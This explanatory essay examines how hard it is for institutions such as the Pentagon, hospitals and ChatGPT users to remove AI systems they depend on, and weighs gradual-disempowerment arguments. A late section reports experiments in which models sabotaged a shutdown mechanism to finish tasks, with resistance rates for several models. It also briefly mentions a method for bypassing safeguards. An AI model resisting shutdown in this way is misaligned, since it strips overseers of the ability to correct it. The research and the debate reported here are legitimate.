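In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's security checks for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks. Among other uses, the military ran it through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that supports intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that Claude's main task was to summarize large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them faster than a human analyst could.

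Claude served as an advisor to the military. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude ran on top of existing software and was not connected to weapons.

Senior officials seem to have noticed their dependence only in January 2026, after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had involved its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a sign that they might lose access. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, realized that the software might fail or refuse a request in the middle of the next operation. According to Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, he took this concern to Hegseth, and the leadership had what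 he called a "whoa moment". Anthropic had held this power long before anyone thought about it, which is consistent with Emerson's theory.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and argued that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. Anthropic insisted on explicit bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and later sued the government for what it called illegal retaliation.

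### The order to stop

On February 27, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The plan from the first day was to change suppliers and keep using AI. Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

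The formal designation followed in early March. CBS News dates it to March 5, and Air Force Times to March 3. On March 6 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a memo giving military commanders and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, starting with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense.

The memo also allowed exemptions beyond the deadline. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that Davies would consider them only for activities critical to national security "where no viable alternative exists". The Pentagon evidently thought that some units might have no fallback. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected many requests because contractors would struggle to certify that none of their software contained open-source code from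 Anthropic. The Pentagon does not seem to have published how many exemptions it granted.

Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that it was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. On March 17, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in those operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

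### Resistance from staff

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. Staff and contractors told Air Force Times in March they thought Claude was better than the alternatives. One contractor complained that the Pentagon's technical staff had only just got operators comfortable with AI. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline.

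Others complied and went back to older tools. An official said that staff were now using programs such as Microsoft Excel to do by hand some searches of large datasets that Claude used to handle. This is the only reported instance of Pentagon staff doing Claude's work without AI. The report does not cover how much slower the work became or how long this lasted.

Forecasts of the disruption varied widely. Joe Saunders, who runs the defense contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Two people familiar with Maven said that many of its prompts and workflows had been built with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and one of them expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software. MeriTalk reports that Michael expected "minimal" disruption because the department had already deployed OpenAI's models and workflows were similar across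 models.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing Claude with another model was simple. The hard work was in the security reviews, the connections to other software and the habits of the users. Operators who had spent months with Claude had learned by trial and error which of its outputs to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. If so, people are worse at overruling a new advisor for a time, even when it is just as accurate as the old one.

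### How the deadline moved

Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27, and the 180 days in Davies's first memo would have ended on September 2. On April 2 Davies signed a second, almost identical memo, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense obtained the second memo and found one important difference, which was that Davies no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk (*Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026).

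The order then moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on May 21. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a notice requiring them to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them all by September 1. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any who learned of the requirement from this notice, which came 98 days after the April memo, had 54 days to remove the products.

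Even finding the software was difficult. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought relies on Claude. The hospital group would have the same problem if its suppliers used the AI system through their own accounts.

The Pentagon added replacements as the deadline approached. On May 1 it announced agreements with eight companies to supply AI for classified networks, although DefenseScoop (2026) noted that it was unclear whether all of them were authorized yet. On August 31 it added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its platform for unclassified work, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

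On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products.

### Conflicting accounts of the end

Michael said on September 10 that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven around the end of September. Both could be right if most Maven users had switched to another model by the summer while some workflows built with Claude remained. But one account may be wrong. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had predicted an easy transition, so he had reasons to describe it as nearly over.

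His 90% figure is also hard to interpret because he did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. If the Pentagon had a hundred systems that used Claude and moved the ninety easiest first, the last ten might need more work than the other ninety combined.

Reports also differ on how late the removal was. A Korean summary of the BBC's report, 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts it at more than a month and calls it unexplained. The dates fit the shorter delay, because October 5 was 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline, though only six days after the one in the April memo.

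A delay of 39 days is a poor measure of how much the Pentagon depended on Claude. Part of the delay came from restarting the removal period, and the Air Force took seven weeks to pass on a short order. Staff who expected a settlement had a reason to wait even if they could manage without Claude. However, the whole removal took a little over seven months, much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had suggested for certification alone. The Pentagon may have sped up its reviews, or the estimate may have been too high for replacing one language model with another.

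### What the Pentagon found out

The Pentagon removed Claude behind schedule and replaced it with other AI models. It learned how hard it was to change suppliers, but very little about how it would work without AI. The hospital group in an earlier example could switch suppliers at a cost of 2 or rebuild its planning department at a cost of 40. The Pentagon's experience is relevant to the first option. If a flaw affected every leading model at once, a smooth move from Claude to ChatGPT would not help predict what happened next.

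The department has not published any measurement of the work it lost by changing suppliers, so even that loss is uncertain. Michael said in September that the move had "been great", and that people on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither judgment came from a controlled comparison, but both may have been fair at the time, because models improved a great deal between March and September.

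One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems. Most of that difference probably had little to do with the loss of Claude. The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's unclassified platform, where staff could not build agents or connect the AI to their email.

The case also left some of the requirements for removal untested. The Pentagon did not have to show that Claude's advice was bad, which is the evidence a dependent organization would find hardest to gather. Davies's first memo warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities in Anthropic's products, but 17 former national security officials called the security grounds a pretext, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026).

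The Pentagon's right to blacklist Anthropic was in dispute throughout. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in the summer. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting on September 25. In October, the former officials asked that court to hear the case again. The lawsuits made it risky for contractors to remove Claude too thoroughly, and some wondered whether to remove it in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

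Few organizations could replace an AI system the way the Pentagon did. Several of the world's leading AI companies wanted its business, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the blacklisting. The Pentagon could also pay for two systems during the handover. A hospital group with six weeks of reserves would have had much more trouble, even with the same seven months to prepare.

Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake whether or not there was a dispute, since any supplier might fall behind its rivals. Using several suppliers makes it easier to remove any one of them, but it does not preserve the skills of the analysts who used to read the reports themselves.

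### Models withdrawn within hours

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models with almost no warning. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It had given Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Perez explains that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

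The government pointed to a method for bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, which was 19 days after the withdrawal.

Anthropic had 90 minutes' warning, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites, so its customers presumably had less. A company halfway through a task with Fable 5 could not have trained anyone or tested a replacement in that time.

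Nobody seems to have published a study of how customers coped. Most of them probably managed well, because they had used Fable 5 for three days at most and could go back to whatever they had used the week before. The network defenders may have had more trouble, because about fifty organizations had been in an Anthropic program for such work since April, long enough to build procedures around the company's models. An interruption after three years of use would be a much harder test.

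In this episode, Anthropic's customers could not keep using their AI system, because they controlled neither the order nor the response to it. The hospital group's directors have the opposite worry, that they could not switch their advisor off when they want to. A good fallback helps in both situations, and organizations have reason to prepare for more than the removals they choose, since those may be the less likely kind.

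### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI first tried to withdraw GPT-4o, long the main model in ChatGPT, on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested, many because they missed GPT-4o's warmth, and some described losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI let paying subscribers use it again.

GPT-5 was immediately available as a substitute, and OpenAI considered it better. But how easily one model can replace another depends on what people were getting from the first. An engineer who wanted working code could judge GPT-5 on its code, while someone who wanted a familiar companion could not get that from a new model.

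The users succeeded by doing what Emerson called joining forces. Thousands of them complained together in the same week and influenced a company with hundreds of millions of users, whereas one subscriber who threatened to leave would have had no influence.

The second withdrawal was much quieter. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it did. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This suggests most people had moved on during the six months when both models were available, but the figure overstates how freely they moved, because newer models were the default and people without a subscription could not choose GPT-4o.

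Institutions had little at stake in either withdrawal. Businesses that had built GPT-4o into their own software used a separate service, which OpenAI left running in August. The case is better evidence about individual attachment than about organizations. Still, a hospital that could easily afford to remove its rostering system might keep it because staff who loved it complained.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

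The best measurements come from Italy, where the data protection authority announced an order on March 31, 2023 that led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in the country. Service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes to protect users' privacy. Programmers in neighboring countries kept access, so economists could compare them with programmers in Italy.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky wrote two studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban. The first, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), examined the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users. The output of Italian programmers fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Italians also began using more tools to get around internet restrictions. They concluded that much of the disruption came from the effort of bypassing the ban.

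Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and also measures code quality, and its results look quite different. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

The larger study is the better guide, and it casts doubt on the famous 50% fall. Beginners may have gained because they had been spending time on poor suggestions they could not judge. Experienced programmers would know which suggestions to keep, so they would have more to lose. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

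Both studies probably provide little evidence about dependence in 2026. ChatGPT was four months old at the time of the ban, so programmers had hardly begun to lose old skills, and it wrote much weaker code than current models do. Many Italians also kept using it through other connections, so the measured effect is smaller than that of a complete withdrawal. At Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code, four weeks without any AI would surely disrupt more than a few routine tasks.

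The table compares the four cases, with a separate row for each GPT-4o withdrawal.

| Case | Warning time | Substitute available | Duration | Measured loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Six months, later about seven | Other AI models, most of them added during the removal | No return planned | None published | Removal complete by early October |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 90 minutes for Anthropic | Older Claude models and rivals' models | 19 days until full return | None published | Restored in stages |
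| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | GPT-5 | Days | None published | Restored for paying subscribers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer OpenAI models | Permanent in ChatGPT | None published | Retired |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Almost none | Ways around the ban, and other coding tools | Four weeks | About 50% of output for two days in one study; mixed effects in a larger one | Restored |

Losses were measured only in the Italian case, among individuals who had used the system for a few months. The Pentagon had relied on Claude for longer and for more serious work, but its losses are known only from the remarks of people who had taken sides in the dispute. In every case, people could turn to another AI system or get around the block, so none of the five withdrawals forced a whole institution to work without AI.

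### What short outages can measure

Outages may help show how losing an AI system affects its users, because they happen without warning and are unrelated to how well the users are doing. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2024), Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading volume in the American stock market fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had just released news. Some investors had apparently been using ChatGPT to make sense of the news and traded less without it.

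The study is good evidence that people were relying on the system, but trading less does not necessarily hurt investors, since one who puts off a bad purchase by three hours is better off.

Outages also tend to be too short to reveal how dependent an organization is. Suppose the hospital group's AI system draws up the next week's rosters every Friday. If it goes down for three hours on a Tuesday, the wards lose nothing, even though they could not produce a roster without it. If the same outage falls on a Friday afternoon, managers may wait until the evening, and an economist who compared their output for the week with another hospital's would find no effect.

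A short outage can exaggerate dependence too. Staff who expect the system back by lunchtime have no reason to look for the old spreadsheet or phone a retired planner, so hourly output may fall to zero in an office that could recover half of it within a week. The Italian programmers' output changed over several days for much the same reason. To learn what the hospital group would lose without its advisor, an economist would need an outage long enough for several rosters to fall due and for staff to stop expecting the system back.

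## Whether dependence could become a catastrophe

If one hospital group cannot switch off a bad rostering system, care on its wards suffers, but nearby hospitals can take some of its patients and lend it planners. If every hospital in the country relies on the same system, none can help the others. Some researchers argue that dependence on AI could spread through a whole society in this way, until people permanently lose the ability to correct what goes wrong.

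In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues use the title phrase for a process in which people could slowly lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI filled most of these roles, governments would have less reason to look after their citizens, much as some states funded by oil can ignore theirs. In the most extreme case, people could no longer obtain food or land. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

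*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts more weight on the harm that switching AI off would do. Its passage on the erosion of control describes companies that hand over more and more decisions to AI to keep pace with rivals, while people lose the skills they would need to take charge again. Eventually, halting the systems would cut off people's livelihoods. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each decision to delegate saves time or money and looks sensible at the time.

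Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious. They ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice" and stress that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep replacements and institutions that can change the arrangement.

### The argument in six steps

None of these works sets out the argument about advisors in exactly this form, but together they supply its parts:

1. AI advice gives an advantage to organizations that follow it.
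2. Their competitors adopt it so as not to fall behind.
3. Fallbacks decay because nobody uses them.
4. The cost of removal rises.
5. Evidence of harm arrives late, or reaches people only through the AI systems themselves.
6. A harmful system therefore stays in place in many institutions at once.

AI advice clearly gives an advantage in some kinds of work, such as software research at Anthropic. It is less clear that competition forces everyone else to follow. Companies where AI writes far less of the code than at Anthropic are still in business, though that may not last.

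The history of nuclear weapons and Fogbank is good evidence that unused fallbacks decay. Kulveit and colleagues add that the decay can start before AI can do the work. If students expect software to replace planners within five years, few will train as planners, and hospitals will run short of them even if the software works poorly. Direct evidence that AI use erodes skills is fairly good for students and mixed for doctors. Some models predict a collapse at certain thresholds, but nobody has confirmed those thresholds.

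If an institution's fallbacks decay, removing its AI system should become harder. But nobody seems to have measured how hard it is to remove the same system from the same institution in two different years. Experiments show that people miss errors in AI advice, but they don't measure how long a whole institution takes to notice that a system is doing harm.

The conclusion is conjecture. There is no well-documented case of many institutions keeping an AI system they knew was doing serious harm because they could not manage without it. Such cases would be hard to find, since few institutions would want to admit to one.

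A chain of likely steps can also lead to an unlikely conclusion. If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the whole chain would have about a 26% chance. At 50% each, the chance would be less than 2%. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that evidence for one step does not support the entire pathway.

Even if all six steps are true, the result may fall well short of a catastrophe. A purchasing system that wasted 9% of every hospital's supply budget for ten years would be very expensive, but the hospitals could still replace it in the eleventh year. Permanent disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, requires that people lose both their influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic way of getting it back. They point out that failing to recover by some date does not prove recovery is impossible. Countries that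 lost technical knowledge have usually rebuilt it, slowly and at great expense.

Dependence alone would not make the loss permanent, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would become so if people also lost their bargaining power. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders, but this gives them little leverage over a government that no longer needs them. An institution that depends on AI but still needs its staff has not reached that point.

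In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that current AI systems are likely to destroy universities, the free press and the rule of law, because they erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people from one another. If they are right, an AI system could badly damage an institution without ever giving it harmful advice.

### What it costs to remove an advisor alone

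An organization that gives up its AI advisor while its rivals keep theirs loses money that they don't. Suppose the hospital group competes with four others for contracts from the same insurers, and all five use the same AI system. Without it, each group would spend 10 more on staff and supplies. A group that gave it up alone would also have to charge more than its rivals, and would lose contracts worth 30. The harm from keeping the system, if it happens, would cost each group 100.

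| | One group removes it | All five remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra staff and supplies | 10 | 10 |
| Contracts lost to rivals | 30 | 0 |
| Removal cost for each group | 40 | 10 |
| Removal threshold | 40% | 10% |

If the directors of all five groups think serious harm is 30% likely, each group will keep the system, although all five would be better off removing it together. If they did, they would all be looking for planners at the same time, and the shortage would raise the cost. If the cost rose from 10 to 25, removing the system together would still be worthwhile, but only barely.

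Competition can weaken fallbacks in the same way. A group that pays six people to keep practicing manual rostering has higher costs every year than a rival that doesn't, and it may see no benefit for a decade.

Competition can also get rid of a harmful advisor. If an advisor's purchasing advice wastes money every month, a group that stops following it will have lower costs than its rivals and can win contracts from them. Competition protects a harmful advisor mainly when the harm comes years after the savings, or falls on patients and taxpayers instead of the groups that use the advisor.

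Armed forces are under more pressure to use AI than hospitals are, because losing a war can do far more harm than losing a contract. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that a military leader who declined to adopt a superior AI system might look irresponsible, even though operations would become too complex for people to oversee. The Pentagon gave up Claude during a war, but it never had to fight without AI.

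Rules can change the incentives, but Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it. If only some countries adopt the limits, the countries where people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they still believe people can intervene.

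Keeping a person involved in every decision may not be enough to preserve human influence. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AI working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, and their work reflects the AI assistants' values more than their human members' values, people could lose influence while still holding the jobs.

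### How an AI advisor differs from a human one

An AI advisor is easier to remove than a human one in several ways. A company that holds a copy of a model can switch it off for a month and then restart exactly the same model, whereas a dismissed chief engineer may have taken another job by then. Staff can also test a model without offending it, by asking it the same question a hundred times, planting errors in its data, or comparing it with last year's version. Rival companies sell substitutes, and no AI advisor has yet commanded armed guards, as Sejanus did.

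But the hospital group rents access to its system and has no copy of its own, so its control over the system depends partly on the supplier. The group can stop sending questions, but only the supplier can restore last month's version after a bad update, and the supplier can withdraw the system while the group still needs it.

A supplier with thousands of customers also faces a much harder decision about removing a system than any one customer does. Suppose it has 1,000 hospital customers and discovers a fault that will make 50 of them lose 100 each, or 5,000 in total. If every hospital would lose 40 without the system, withdrawing it everywhere would cause a loss of 40,000, so the supplier should leave it running. If the supplier can withdraw it from only the 50 affected hospitals, the loss is 2,000 and removal is clearly worthwhile. Suppliers cannot always limit a withdrawal to the affected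 customers, as Anthropic found in June 2026 when it had to withdraw two models from everyone.

Organizations can also adopt AI much faster than they can reverse the decision. Kulveit and colleagues note that a human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. A hospital could replace twelve planners with AI in a week, then need several years to train twelve more.

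Human advisors retire or die, so any organization that has lasted a century has had plenty of practice replacing them. Suppliers retire old AI models too, which gives customers practice switching models but none working without AI. Oberman considers persistence, not intelligence, the dangerous capability of a system that can only give advice.

### One fault in a thousand institutions

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different AI system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing badly in any year, independently of the others. About ten hospitals will have a failure each year, and almost never more than 25, so the rest can help them. If all 1,000 use the same system, none will have a failure in about 99 years out of 100, and in the other year they will all have one at once. The average number of failures per year is the same, but when the shared system fails, there are no working hospitals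 left to help.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing this problem in 2021. They showed that a shared decision-making method can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than less precise methods that fail independently.

Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect, because their models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

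Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People would probably agree more than a third of the time too. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models look as if they shared an error when both had found the right answer. These problems probably explain some of the overlap, but it is hard to know how much.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unqualified, and careful human recruiters might have turned them down too. But a qualified applicant whom the models ranked too low would have had few other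 employers to try.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found that each pair's errors had a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. This measure exaggerates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance will have perfectly correlated errors, even if they reached their forecasts in different ways, because their errors depend only on whether each event happened.

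Shared errors also make it harder to use one AI system to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, each grader tended to overrate models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. If a hospital asked a second AI system to audit the first one's purchasing advice, the audit could miss errors for the same reason. The grading study is the best evidence so far that signs of harm may reach people only through systems that make the same errors.

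The number of advisors can also be misleading. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 AI agents build portfolios by different methods and another acts as chief investment officer. The paper warns that if all the agents run on one language model, the 21 seemingly different methods could amount to "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models and combining them with conventional calculations that do not rely on a language model.

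### The comparison with electricity

Modern societies already depend on systems they could not switch off. A month without electricity would be a disaster in any large city, yet few people think everyone should be trained to live without it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to power grids as a warning, because shutting a grid down would be immensely expensive, but the same comparison can be used to argue that such dependence is nothing to fear.

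That argument is partly right. A society could depend on AI in general and remain fairly safe, as long as it could remove any particular system. We depend on electricity without needing the power to abolish it, but engineers need to be able to shut down one faulty power station while the others keep running, and hospitals need generators in case the shutdown goes wrong.

But everyone in a hospital notices a power failure immediately, whereas the hospital could follow poor purchasing advice for years without realizing it. Unlike a power station, an AI advisor might well also write the report on whether the hospital should keep using it.

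Dependence on electricity is also less safe than it looks. Hospitals, telephones and water pumps need power, and the crews who restore it need telephones. Sienicki and Sienicki cite mathematical work by Buldyrev and colleagues in which two networks that depend on each other are more fragile than either is alone. The model does not show how likely real networks are to fail this way, and backup supplies can stop a failure from spreading.

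### Depending on a reliable advisor

Depending on an advisor that gives good advice may seem harmless. If the real chance of serious harm is one in a million, it does not matter that removing the advisor is worthwhile only above a 90% chance (the removal threshold).

It is hard to know that the chance is so low. An AI system with a 40% chance of a serious failure each year would still have about a 5% chance of going six years without one. If 1,000 hospitals each had such a system and the failures were independent, nearly 50 of them would see no serious failures in six years and could easily believe their systems were safe.

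Hospitals that share one model can pool their records. In six years, a thousand hospitals would collect six thousand years of experience, and all of them could learn from a fault at one. But even a record that long covers only past events, so it gives little indication of what would happen after the next update, during an epidemic unlike earlier ones, or if an intruder altered the recommendations.

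Even perfect advice does not protect the group from a supplier that raises its price because leaving would be so expensive.

### Whether AI would resist being switched off

Many arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe assume that a dangerous system would be hard to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines four arguments for this assumption and concludes that each needs substantial further assumptions or evidence.

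One argument is that an AI system will resist shutdown because staying on would help it achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that an existential catastrophe would defeat many of those goals. Anyone who argues that a system will resist shutdown therefore has to say what its goals are and how it weighs them.

Another argument relies on experiments such as those by Schlatter and colleagues, in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish math problems. Thorstad points out that nothing terrible would have happened if the models had carried on. When the user's prompt told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its resistance to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated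 resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions and it prefers the outcome of staying on to the outcome of being shut down, it will try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. An urgent request is a sign that carrying on could end badly, so it gives a system that cares about the outcome a new reason to comply. He compares such a system to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when its owner says so.

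Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argue that an AI system will probably resist being shut down in situations it never encountered in training. They assume that the system is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that would have produced the right behavior during training. Many of those sets would lead it to stay on in a new situation, and few would lead it to shut down. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because AI systems apply what they have learned to similar cases. For example, a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

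These criticisms do not affect the argument about dependence, which applies equally to systems that accept shutdown. In his reply to Thornley, Thorstad assumes that someone requests the shutdown, but directors who cannot run their wards without the system may never do so. However, he is right to demand that people state and defend their assumptions. The argument about dependence itself assumes that the difficulty of removing a system grows faster than the harm at stake, that rivals fail to act together, and that the harm is both grave and lasting.

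Thorstad also warns that some methods of making AI accept shutdown reduce its performance. If so, companies under pressure from rivals may be reluctant to use them, just as they may be reluctant to pay for fallbacks.

### Resistance and the belief that handover is inevitable

People may refuse to let this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the feedback that makes disempowerment worse. He argues that people have always interpreted, regulated and fought over new technology, so a society is unlikely to slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects conflict, reversals and sudden changes of direction, which would make a smooth decline less likely but not necessarily make the future safer.

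Some opposition already exists in the United States. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a poll in which 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data center in their community. But someone who campaigns against a data center may still approve staff rosters written by an AI system at work. People also have to notice a harm before they can organize against it. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising to weaken the opposition.

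Jedlička also points out that beliefs about the future can make themselves true, as when customers who expect a bank to fail all withdraw their money. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the AI industry has such a belief. He told a lecture audience that the industry largely accepts a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments, because people think it is inevitable rather than good (The Harvard Crimson: *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). A hospital director who shared that belief would see little point in paying to train new planners, and without them the hospital would be unable to take back control.

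In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. According to Mills, Meta's Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had spoken out against such a handover. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Castro reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug.

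An institution can become dependent on AI without anyone wanting to hand over authority. The hospital group's directors let AI complete one task after another, starting with the rosters, without ever deciding that it should run their hospitals. Altman described a similar danger in July 2025, when he said that society could come to rely on AI systems it cannot understand and veer off course "without a drop of malevolence from anyone" (The Washington Times, 2025).

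## How organizations and laws can keep removal possible

An organization that wants to keep the ability to remove its AI advisor has to spend money on that ability while the advisor is still working well. The table lists six ways to preserve it and the requirement for removal that each one mainly protects.

| Measure | Requirement it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regular practice without AI | Fallback | Slower work during practice |
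| Rehearsed shutdowns | Technical means and fallback | Disruption, and some risk of mistakes |
| Staff kept as a reserve | Fallback | Salaries for people the organization rarely needs |
| A second supplier | Fallback, if only one supplier fails | A second contract and more training |
| Independent sources of information | Evidence | Audits, and some decisions made without the advisor |
| An exit plan written before adoption | Right to remove, and ability to absorb losses | Negotiation, and perhaps a higher price |

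### Two cases of manual operation

The best-known tests of manual work come from cyberattacks that disabled ordinary computers and control systems, not AI advisors. On December 23, 2015, attackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and disconnected about 30 substations, leaving roughly 225,000 customers without power. They also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that let operators control circuit breakers remotely.

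The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, which restored power within about one to six hours. Repairing the control systems took much longer, and more than two months later workers still had to operate some breakers manually. They could do so because the substations had kept their manual switches and the crews knew how to use them. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* that many American control systems had no manual backup, so a similar attack in the United States might be harder to recover from.

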